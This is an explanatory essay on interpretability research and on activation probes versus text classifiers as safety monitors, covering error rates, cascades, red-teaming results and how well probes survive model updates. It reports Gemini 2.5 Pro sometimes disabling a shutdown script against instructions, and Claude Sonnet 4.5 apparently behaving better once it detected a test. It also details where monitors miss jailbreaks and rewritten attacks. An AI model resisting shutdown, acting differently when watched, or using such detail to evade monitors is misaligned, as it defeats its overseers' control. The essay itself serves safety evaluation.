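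The third type of output is the agenda paper, which sets out what a field should do next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is the main example, and one of the clearest cases of companies and nonprofits working together. Lee Sharkey, then at the nonprofit Apollo Research, led about 30 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI, METR and several universities. The paper came out in January 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that September.

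Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. All three have unsolved problems. Sparse autoencoders are one way to do the first step, but no one has shown that they split a network into its true parts. They also discuss how to use interpretability to monitor models and predict their behaviour, and how it could inform policy. The long author list does not imply agreement on priorities. It includes Nanda, whose team changed direction later that year.

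Circuit tracing also became a shared project. Anthropic's fellows released an open version, and Goodfire lists a June 2025 replication on a simple known mechanism and *The Circuits Research Landscape*, an August 2025 review by Lindsey and others. Researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind, Goodfire and EleutherAI worked on the review. Such cooperation makes it less likely that a method works only for its inventors. But the shared work is on open models, so it provides little evidence about whether a method would work in a product.

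### The pragmatic turn and its critics

Nanda's team used to aim for a near-complete explanation of how a network works. Since late 2025 it has instead started with a goal that matters for making advanced AI safe, such as stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested. The team then looks for a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that would show progress towards the goal, and tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but usually for only about two weeks before checking whether it has led to anything they can demonstrate.

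Nanda's favourite example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations as it ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Years of work on sparse autoencoders did not produce a better method for this task.

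In another example, DeepMind's interpretability researchers explained a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning, without using activations. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. Its reasoning showed that it was confused about whether to finish the maths or let itself be switched off. Once the researchers added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. The team had full access to the model's internals and didn't need them, which suggests that examining internals isn't always the better way to understand a model's behaviour.

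The main objection is that important discoveries seldom begin with a plan for their use. One critic of the team's posts asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their work would change the world before doing it, and then pursuing only the plans that would produce results within ten years. On this view, researchers who insist on measurable progress will make many small improvements to safety but never arrive at a real theory of intelligence. The critic thought much of the field had quietly given up on finding one.

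A reply to this critic was that most progress comes from small steps, and that many people disagree that only a deep theory can prevent disaster. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But the team thinks researchers enjoy this kind of work and will do too much of it if left to themselves. Its case also depends on timing, because a theory that takes twenty years to mature will arrive too late if very powerful AI is only a few years away.

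The history of probes gives some support to each side. Alain and Bengio wanted to understand the layers of image models, and I doubt a proxy task for catching chatbot misuse would have led anyone to their method in 2016. Sparse autoencoders also came from research into how models work, but DeepMind's team lost months on them because it lacked a practical test. It seems reasonable to let any motive inspire a method, as long as the method is tested strictly before anyone relies on it. Lindsey's group at Anthropic works more or less this way, exploring freely and using objective tasks mainly to check what it has found.

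For safeguards, the pragmatists have the better argument. A developer has to know how often a monitor fails and what it costs, and an explanation of how the model works does not provide either number. Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction and now emphasizes work that could help within 6 to 18 months.

### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that reopened the older and more ambitious project. He had helped write *Zoom In*, which introduced the neuron for cats and cars, and had started OpenAI's project to describe neurons automatically. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread the evidence. The essay argues that most neurons have one understandable job and that researchers can study them without first untangling the network with a sparse autoencoder.

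Cammarata begins with the famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which share a pointed V shape. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables too, but not to a snail's shell. Cammarata also retrained the same image model with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer made sense to him, but he says 99 to 100% of them do in the new version.

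Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixtures arise through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to more and more related things as training goes on. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron had two unrelated functions. Under superposition, by contrast, unrelated things share a neuron because they rarely occur at the same time. If Cammarata is right, things usually share a neuron for a reason that a patient researcher can find.

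His most quoted figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 90% of neuron poles had one main job, around 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand some 2 to 4%. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, so each neuron has two, positive and negative. People often repeat the figure as 90% of neurons, which is a stronger claim, because a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one main job each.

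In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns against comparing the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI's project could interpret in 2023, because the two numbers do not measure the same thing. The models, the tools and the standard for success are all different. A fairer comparison is Cammarata's return to GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but a different definition of "one main meaning" could change the figure much more.

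Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but early readers wanted one. He also suggests that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels this idea highly speculative.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon was less careful, and thought that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful but hedged response, describes what success could lead to, including something like a near-perfect brain scan running constantly on deployed models. Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s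 Eye*.

Specialists were less enthusiastic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Nanda, who found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still mix meanings. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

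Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because naming the parts of a network is different from knowing how they work together. Nanda makes a similar point in a joke reported by Hindustan Times, that a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Naming the parts is also incomplete, and the gaps add up. If a behaviour depends on 20 neuron poles, each with an independent 90% chance of having one main job, the probability that all 20 do is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. A researcher may not need all 20 to get the gist of the behaviour, but could well need them to rule out a hidden plan.

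Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass and found that the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The comparison was with random text, which made the test easier, since it is much easier to tell a passage about Colorado from random text than from one about Utah. A harder test was to replace a neuron with a simulation based on its description. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues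 accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Two later studies addressed different parts of the claim. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In its samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps produce the name John both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone looking only at the inputs would see two unrelated subjects, but the neuron does the same thing for both. These results from outside Cammarata's company are good support for his claim.

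The sparsity result looks weaker. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Goodfire's model needed only 7.8% of the neurons in the parts that it uses for a given token. The Gemma 3 models, which use all their neurons for every token, needed between 21.5% and 37.9%. Larger Gemma 3 models needed a smaller share, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Understanding a frontier model neuron by neuron would therefore mean interpreting more neurons for each token, even if each neuron is clearer.

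A safeguard that monitors neurons would need about as little extra computation as a probe, because the model already computes their activity. A sparse autoencoder needs more. If the neurons also had reliable descriptions, a developer could see why the monitor had raised an alarm. Sparse autoencoders once looked promising for much the same reasons. But describing neurons won't necessarily help catch harmful requests, and a monitor made of neurons would still have to outperform a plain linear probe.

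### What papers leave out

A lot of internal work goes unpublished. Nanda mentions that his team had been reading transcripts from Gemini 3's training and had found plenty of strange behaviour, but he does not describe it. Companies can have good reasons not to publish. A detailed account of a monitor would help attackers evade it, and a paper about an unreleased model would inform competitors. When a company publishes nothing on a subject, outsiders can't tell whether it has no results, bad results or results it would rather keep private.

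The published work is also selective. Teams tend to write up the methods that worked and leave out the rest, which made DeepMind's frankness about sparse autoencoders especially useful. One reader thanked Nanda for it, remarking that most people change direction quietly. Goodfire has an obvious interest in people believing that its customers' models are readable. Cammarata's essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters and says the companion paper gives more detail on one of them, Kimi K3, but according to inneratom-ai, the sparsity figures in that paper all come from the one Qwen model. The reason may be mundane, such as the cost of running Kimi K3, but for now readers have to take the claim about the largest models on trust.

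The number of papers on a method also doesn't show how close it is to use. Nearly everything described here is a research result, and much of it would be far too slow or expensive to run on live traffic. Neuronpedia's list is full of sparse autoencoders, which DeepMind found worse than a linear probe at detecting known concepts. Probes get much less coverage in the literature on how models work, but Google has put them into Gemini.

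## How well probes detect harmful requests compared with text classifiers

A published test supports the use of probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with Gemini models that classified the same prompts from their text. The task is hard because a request for an attack can look much like a defender's question about the same weakness, and both resemble everyday programming. Anthropic has published two similar comparisons, on requests about biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. In all three studies, probes did about as well as some text classifiers that use far more computation, and combining the two gave the best results.

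### The Gemini data and how the team scored errors

The DeepMind team trained its probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short prompts, and set their thresholds using other short prompts. It then tested the probes on nine datasets.

Four of the sets were harmless: ordinary short prompts, short security questions that look like attacks, multi-turn conversations about security, and very long prompts full of code, averaging over 900,000 tokens. The other five were harmful: short attacks, multi-turn attacks, attacks inside long prompts, attacks combined with publicly known jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), and attacks that an AI model had rewritten to escape detection, which the team calls automated red teaming. Even for ordinary prompts, the team used only non-coding prompts to set thresholds and only coding prompts in the test. The results therefore measure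 how well a detector handles distribution shift, where the test data differs from the training data.

To rank the detectors, the team combined the nine error rates into one number:

weighted error = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₉e₉) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₉)

Each e is a false positive or false negative rate, and each w is its weight. The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for false negatives and 2 for false positives on security questions that look like attacks. Wrongly flagging an extra 0.1% of ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as missing an extra 1% of attacks. The team chose these weights because real attacks are very rare and it almost never wants to flag an ordinary user.

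### Turning many token scores into one

The probes differ mostly in how they combine token scores. The simplest probe takes the mean. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which ten belong to a harmful request and score 8, while the rest score −1. The mean is −0.991, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful request.

An attention probe takes a weighted average instead, and learns in training which tokens deserve more weight:

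score = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the list of numbers for token j, after a small network has processed its activations. The learned list v gives the token's score, and the learned list q gives its weight. If q·y is 5 for the ten harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token counts about 148 times as much as an ordinary one, and the result for the 10,000-token prompt rises to 0.16. But in a prompt of 900,000 tokens the result falls back to −0.985, because the ordinary tokens outweigh the harmful ones again. (Real attention probes add up several such averages, called heads.)

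Kramár and colleagues' rolling-window probe avoids this dilution. It computes the attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result. In the example, that result is 8, however long the prompt is. The team also tried MultiMax, which keeps the highest token score for each head.

Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because the probe has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a prompt of 1,000 windows would trigger one about 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 windows about 59% of the time. One MultiMax probe in the study flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts.

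An attention probe trained directly on long prompts did well, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but training took 22 times the computing resources because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The rolling-window probe came close to this result without training on long prompts.

### What the Gemini tests found

The main results for seven of the detectors are below. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

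| Detector | Weighted error | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Red-teaming attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04 | 0.3 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 20.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21 | 0.2 | 16.01 | 13.42 | 20.85 | 33.87 |
| Rolling-window probe, scored with MultiMax | 2.50 | 0.5 | 8.12 | 1.73 | 22.01 | 22.97 |
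| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 2.64 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 42.46 |
| Attention probe | 3.53 | 0.3 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 43.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 3.71 | 0.7 | 11.37 | 55.41 | 27.41 | 41.76 |
| Mean linear probe | 6.18 | 1.05 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 47.56 |

The MultiMax version of the rolling-window probe had a lower error than the plain version, but its results varied much more between training runs, so the team chose the plain version for its later experiments.

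The selected probe and prompted Flash miss the same share of short attacks. The probe misses half as many long attacks as Flash, wrongly flags 6.71% of the short security questions compared with Flash's 14.09%, and misses 2.41% of the known jailbreaks compared with Flash's 8.74%. But it misses about twice as many multi-turn and red-teaming attacks, and it flags more than twice as many ordinary prompts, an error that is weighted heavily. Attackers who adapt to a detector remain a problem for both probes and text classifiers.

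The mean linear probe misses almost every long attack, as the dilution example suggests, and no tuning would make a mean sensitive to ten tokens in 900,000. But its other results may understate how well linear probes work. When Kramár and colleagues ran their linear probe on public data sets, it got a median AUROC of 0.81, while a linear classifier from earlier research got 0.94. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) They attribute the difference to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes. The gap between 6.18% and 2.64% is therefore partly due to tuning.

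Some of the percentages also rest on few examples. The published error rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the team used only 61 such conversations. The selected probe's error rate of 11.48% would then mean that it misclassified seven of them.

The weighted errors are more useful for ranking detectors than as error rates. Applying the published weights to all nine published rates gives about 3.1% for Flash instead of 2.04%, and 4.2% for the selected probe instead of 2.64%, so Flash has the lower error in both versions.

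### A claim that the results do not support

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the rolling-window probe with MultiMax has an error of 2.50%, which is lower than that of Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three Gemini models, but higher than those of Flash and Pro. This contradicts their claim that the probe "outperforms all LLMs". The fourth version of the paper still contains both the claim and these results.

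The claim may date from an earlier scoring method. The team first gave false negatives a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. Under the old weights, the selected probe has an error of 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. The MultiMax version, which the claim is about, has an error of 0.95%, slightly worse than Pro's. But the selected probe's 0.88% comes from using a stricter threshold, at which it misses 16.71% of short attacks and 69.61% of red-teaming attacks. Whether a probe beats a language model depends on how many missed attacks a developer would accept to avoid one false alarm.

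The comparison also treats the two kinds of detector differently. The team could adjust each probe's threshold to suit the weights, but the Gemini models only answered yes or no. The probes also had training examples, while the Gemini models had only a written instruction. The team tried eight other instructions and found none that reduced both kinds of error, but further training might have improved the Gemini models. Given these differences and the wide error bars, the best probes and the better Gemini models seem roughly equal on this task. This is a weaker claim than the paper's, though still an impressive result for such small detectors.

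### When almost every request is harmless

A developer also has to consider how rare harmful requests are. Assume that a product receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose also that the selected probe performs as it did on short prompts, with a false positive rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 8.58%:

- Harmful requests caught: 100 × (1 − 0.0858) ≈ 91
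- Harmless requests flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.007 ≈ 70,000

About one alarm in 770 is real. The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

h(1 − FNR) / [h(1 − FNR) + (1 − h)FPR]

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, FNR is the false negative rate and FPR is the false positive rate. When h is tiny, the false positive rate matters far more than the false negative rate. A perfect probe that missed nothing would catch nine more attacks here, and with the same false positive rate it would still produce 70,000 false alarms.

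If every alarm blocked an answer, the developer would refuse 70,000 harmless requests. Prompted Flash alone would reduce this to about 30,000, because it flags 0.3% of ordinary prompts. But the developer would have to run it on all 10 million requests.

A second check on the flagged requests can cut false positives to a manageable number. Suppose a text classifier checks the roughly 70,000 flagged requests, clears 99% of the harmless ones and confirms 95% of the real attacks. The system then flags about 700 harmless requests and 87 harmful ones, so about one in nine flagged requests is a real attack. The classifier has to check only 0.7% of the traffic.

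This depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. Harmless requests that the probe wrongly flags are probably harder than average to classify, such as a security student's question about a famous attack, and the text classifier may wrongly flag them too. If it did so for 20% of them instead of 1%, 14,000 false alarms would remain. The classifier also can't catch attacks that the probe misses, so a developer would lower the probe's threshold and accept more false alarms from it.

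### How a cascade divides the work

Kramár and colleagues' cascade treats a request as harmless if its probe score is at or below a lower threshold and as harmful if the score is at or above an upper one. A Gemini model classifies requests that score in between.

To choose the thresholds, the team first tried a band of equal width on each side of a single cut-off. This wastes effort if the probe is more reliable on one side than the other. A better method starts by sending every request to the language model and then works out which ones the probe could take over at the least cost in errors. Take the k requests with the lowest probe scores. If the probe passes all of them as harmless, the total loss changes by

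L(k) = Σ (loss from the probe's verdict − loss from the language model's verdict)

summed over those k requests. L(k) can be negative. Suppose the 1,000 lowest-scoring requests are all harmless but the language model would wrongly flag three of them. Letting the probe decide saves 1,000 calls to the language model and removes three errors. A matching function, R(k), gives the change in loss when the probe flags the k highest-scoring requests.

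The choices at the bottom and top of the range are independent, so the total change is the sum of the two functions. After smoothing each curve, the method repeatedly moves whichever threshold adds the least error per call saved. This gives a curve showing the lowest error the cascade can reach for each number of calls. At some points on this curve, the system must choose at random between two pairs of thresholds, but this is never necessary at the point with the lowest error.

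The cascade's benefit depends on which requests the developer sends to Flash. If the developer sent a random 8%, the weighted error would be roughly 0.92 × 2.64 + 0.08 × 2.04 = 2.59%, hardly better than the probe alone. Kramár and colleagues sent the 8% about which the probe was least certain, and got an error below that of either detector. However, they plotted the results of many thresholds on the test data, and the best point on such a plot tends to slightly overstate accuracy. Most of the points also have overlapping error bars.

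### What the cost figures refer to

According to the paper, a probe used alone costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language model, not counting the cost of training the probe.

A cascade saves much less, because it still uses the language model for some requests. If running the language model on every request costs 1, then

cost of the cascade = cost of the probe + f

where f is the share of requests sent on, assuming that these cost as much as the average request. The probe adds less than 0.0001, so f is nearly the whole cost. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of a probe and Flash has a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of Flash's cost, which corresponds to an f of about 2%. The cascade with the lowest error sends on 8%, which would make it about twelve times cheaper than Flash. An appendix puts the share for the same cascade at about 3%, so the exact saving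 at that point is unclear.

The text classifier would be affordable at any of these figures. A developer that has accepted the cost of running a probe and a language model on 2% of its traffic has little financial reason to drop the language model. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to lead developers to replace text classifiers with probes.

### Anthropic's cheap monitors

Anthropic had already compared probes with text classifiers of several sizes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Cunningham and colleagues trained both kinds of detector on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Four of the text classifiers were smaller than the model they protected and would cost roughly 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run. All the detectors read only the prompt.

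The team measured the share of harmful prompts each detector caught at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. It put these rates on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.1% to 1% counted as much as 1% to 10%. This measure suits the problem better than ordinary AUROC, which depends mostly on false positive rates too high for any product.

The best linear probes performed about as well as a text classifier costing 2% of the main model. One of them used an exponential moving average, which updates the score after each token:

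Eₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5Eₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the probe's score for token t, between 0 and 1, and the final result is the highest value of E. A sustained signal counts for more than a single spike, because one token with a score of 1 after a run of zeros brings E to 0.5, while three in a row bring it to 0.875. A probe that used the plain mean did worse than even the smallest text classifier.

A linear probe that used a moving average did badly in the Gemini study, which tested for cyberattacks. It caught 98% of long attacks but also flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations, for a weighted error of 8.63%. The same design had worked well for biological weapons at another company. The prompts, models and training settings all differed between the two studies, so it is hard to say which of them caused the gap.

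The strongest detector that used little compute was a retrained copy of the main model's last layer, rather than a probe. The team trained only this copy to recognise harmful prompts, so the detector could reuse the earlier layers' computation. It performed about as well as the text classifier that used 25% as much compute as the main model, while using an estimated 4% or so. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. The 4% figure and the team's 0.1% figure for a probe are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret.

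Cunningham and colleagues also tested cascades, in which a detector that needs little compute checks every prompt and passes suspicious ones to a classifier as large as the main model. If the moving-average probe went first and passed on 5% of harmless prompts, the cascade would use 5.1% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything, with 0.1% going to the probe and 5% to the large classifier. Cascades that started with this probe or the retrained layer used less than a tenth of the large classifier's compute without performing significantly worse. Some performed slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the first detector cleared many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged, but few harmful ones that it would have caught.

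This result was promising, but it came from a fixed set of prompts. Some of the harmful prompts were written by red-teamers, people Anthropic had asked to try to get past its safeguards, but they had been attacking other systems and did not know about the probes. Nobody had yet tried to get past the low-compute detectors.

### Combining a probe with a text classifier

Anthropic ran that test for *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Cunningham and colleagues also made the task harder by having the probe monitor Claude's answers as Claude wrote them. An answer may look harmless on its own but harmful given the question, so their detectors evaluate the two together.

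Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening. The team solved this by weighting each token in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's score before the sigmoid, averaged over the last 16 tokens. A token with an averaged score of 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with little penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily. The averaging reduces false alarms caused by single tokens.

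On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe almost matched a text classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat a classifier about a third of that size. The probe missed about 1.4% of harmful exchanges when it read all of the model's layers, and more when it read fewer. Kramár and colleagues' probes read only one middle layer, so they might improve if they read more. Anthropic's comparison was also a harder test in one respect, because its text classifiers had been trained for the task. But at thresholds that gave every detector the same refusal rate on general chat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which biologists and chemists might notice even if the average user would not.

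The best detector averaged the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier. It did better than either alone and better than an average of two text classifiers, probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging helps little when two detectors fail on the same exchanges. The researchers chose the best weights for the average using the test set, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

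In the final system, the probe reads everything and sends suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines both scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65. DeepMind's cascade would discard the probe's score at this point and use the language model's output instead, whereas Anthropic's keeps using the probe's score. Anthropic's probe can't flag an exchange by itself, no matter how high its score is.

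### Where the fortyfold saving comes from

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The compute figures are for the safeguard only, with the previous generation set at 100. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. A high-risk success is a method that worked on more than five of them, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk successes | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
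|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier in a cascade | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe accounts for only part of the fortyfold reduction in compute, from 150 to 3.5. Moving from one exchange classifier to a cascade of two text classifiers, along with newer models and other improvements, reduced compute by a factor of 5.4. Replacing the first text classifier with a probe reduced it by a further factor of about 8.

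The factor of 8 follows from the cascade formula. In the cascade of text classifiers, the first uses about a third as much compute as the second and sends on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. A probe uses almost no compute and sent on about 5.5% of traffic, for a total of 0.055 units. Dividing 0.43 by 0.055 gives roughly 8. Most of the reduction comes from not running a text classifier on every exchange, and the rest from sending on fewer exchanges.

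The cost reduction is about 29-fold when measured from the previous generation, which is a more natural baseline than the single exchange classifier, an unusually expensive intermediate step. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the new system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

The 0.05% flag rate comes from the month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The paper contrasts it with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first generation, but the paper's own version of that design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is much smaller. The cascade of two text classifiers refused even less, 0.036%. On 10 million exchanges, the system with the probe would flag about 5,000 and the two text classifiers about 3,600. If 100 exchanges were harmful and the system with the probe caught them all, 98% of its flags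 would be false alarms. The probe clearly costs less here, but it seems to come with slightly more refusals.

The red-teaming results are encouraging, but one success is too few to show that the new system is more robust. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 successes on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the single exchange classifier's rate, the chance of one or none would be nearly 50%. These calculations treat all attempts as equally skilled and independent, which they surely weren't, and the systems also protected different models. The test does suggest that replacing a text classifier with a probe did not make the system obviously easier to defeat under direct attack. Testing against direct attacks was the main thing missing from the 2025 study.

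### Two abstracts for the same paper

The preprint and conference abstracts of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, give different numbers. The preprint abstract gives the fortyfold reduction in computation, the 0.05% refusal rate and over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, and describes probes as part of the system. The abstract on the International Conference on Learning Representations poster page gives a 5.4-fold reduction, a 0.036% refusal rate and over 560,000 red-teaming queries, and mentions probes only at the end, as something the researchers "explore".

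The poster page's 5.4-fold saving and 0.036% refusal rate match the results for the cascade of two text classifiers, which has no probe. Cunningham and colleagues give the same figures in the conference's published proceedings as in the preprint, so the poster page probably kept an abstract from before the shadow deployment, which ended only on 1 January 2026. Anyone who cites the poster page's figures as evidence for probes will understate the savings and slightly understate the refusal rate.

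## Whether probes keep working when models, data and tasks change

In the Gemini and Claude tests, researchers trained and tested each probe on the same version of a model. A developer that updates its models every few weeks also needs to know whether last month's probe still works and how much effort it takes to replace. Several 2026 studies examined these questions using open models.

Most of these studies measure probes by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold, so a developer can't tell from a high value how many false alarms to expect.

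### Why a probe fits only one model

A text classifier takes words as input, so a developer can usually keep it when the model changes. A probe's weights refer to positions in a list of activations, and training does not give those positions a fixed meaning. In the earlier toy example, a request with activations (1.5, 0.5) got a score of 1.5 from a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, so p was 0.82. Suppose an updated model represents the same request as (0.5, 1.5). The old probe's score is now 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, and p falls to 0.18. The information is still there, since a new probe with w = (−1, 2) and the same b would score 1.5 again, but the old probe gives the wrong score without producing an error message.

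An entirely new model may also have a different number of activations, in which case the old probe can't run on it. The developer may then have to collect labelled activations, choose a layer, and train and validate another probe. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, try to avoid this work. They run every model on the same 300 or 600 reference texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. This gives a list of the same length for every model, with each position referring to the same anchor. A probe trained on such lists can move to another model without new labels.

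On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' advantage over guessing, but the loss is still large for a safeguard. On one set of safety prompts, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864. The method looks more useful as a stopgap for the first days after a new model is released than as a replacement for retraining the probes.

### What updates do to a frozen probe

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two small open models and retested them after the models were updated. The probes were meant to detect harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that are unsafe rather than just unsafe-looking. Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs fewer resources to run. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning, or further training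 on a narrower set of texts. With six layers and five training runs per probe, this gave 2,520 completed comparisons.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with a separate add-on (LoRA) | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| The same, merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
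| Fine-tuning a quantized model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantization is meant to preserve a model's behavior, and it mostly had little effect on the probes. Fine-tuning often made them worse, some much more than others. Performance fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of comparisons for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that detect unsafe requests.

The 2,520 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because merging an add-on into the model barely changes its activations. The seven fine-tuning conditions therefore amount to about four different ones on each of two models. The averages also understate the practical damage. High-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the share of cases they detected fell by almost 12 percentage points.

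Duan then repaired the probes without new labels. The method runs the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts and fits a conversion, A, from the new activations, x, to the old ones. The old probe then reads Ax instead of x. In the toy example, A would swap the two numbers back.

Of 216 cases in the repair test, 105 had not degraded enough to need repair, and realignment fixed the other 111. The standard for repair was lenient, because a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70. But probes often recovered much more than that, and those for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. In a separate check, retraining probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the loss, which also suggests that fine-tuning had moved the information rather than erased it.

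### When the threshold fails

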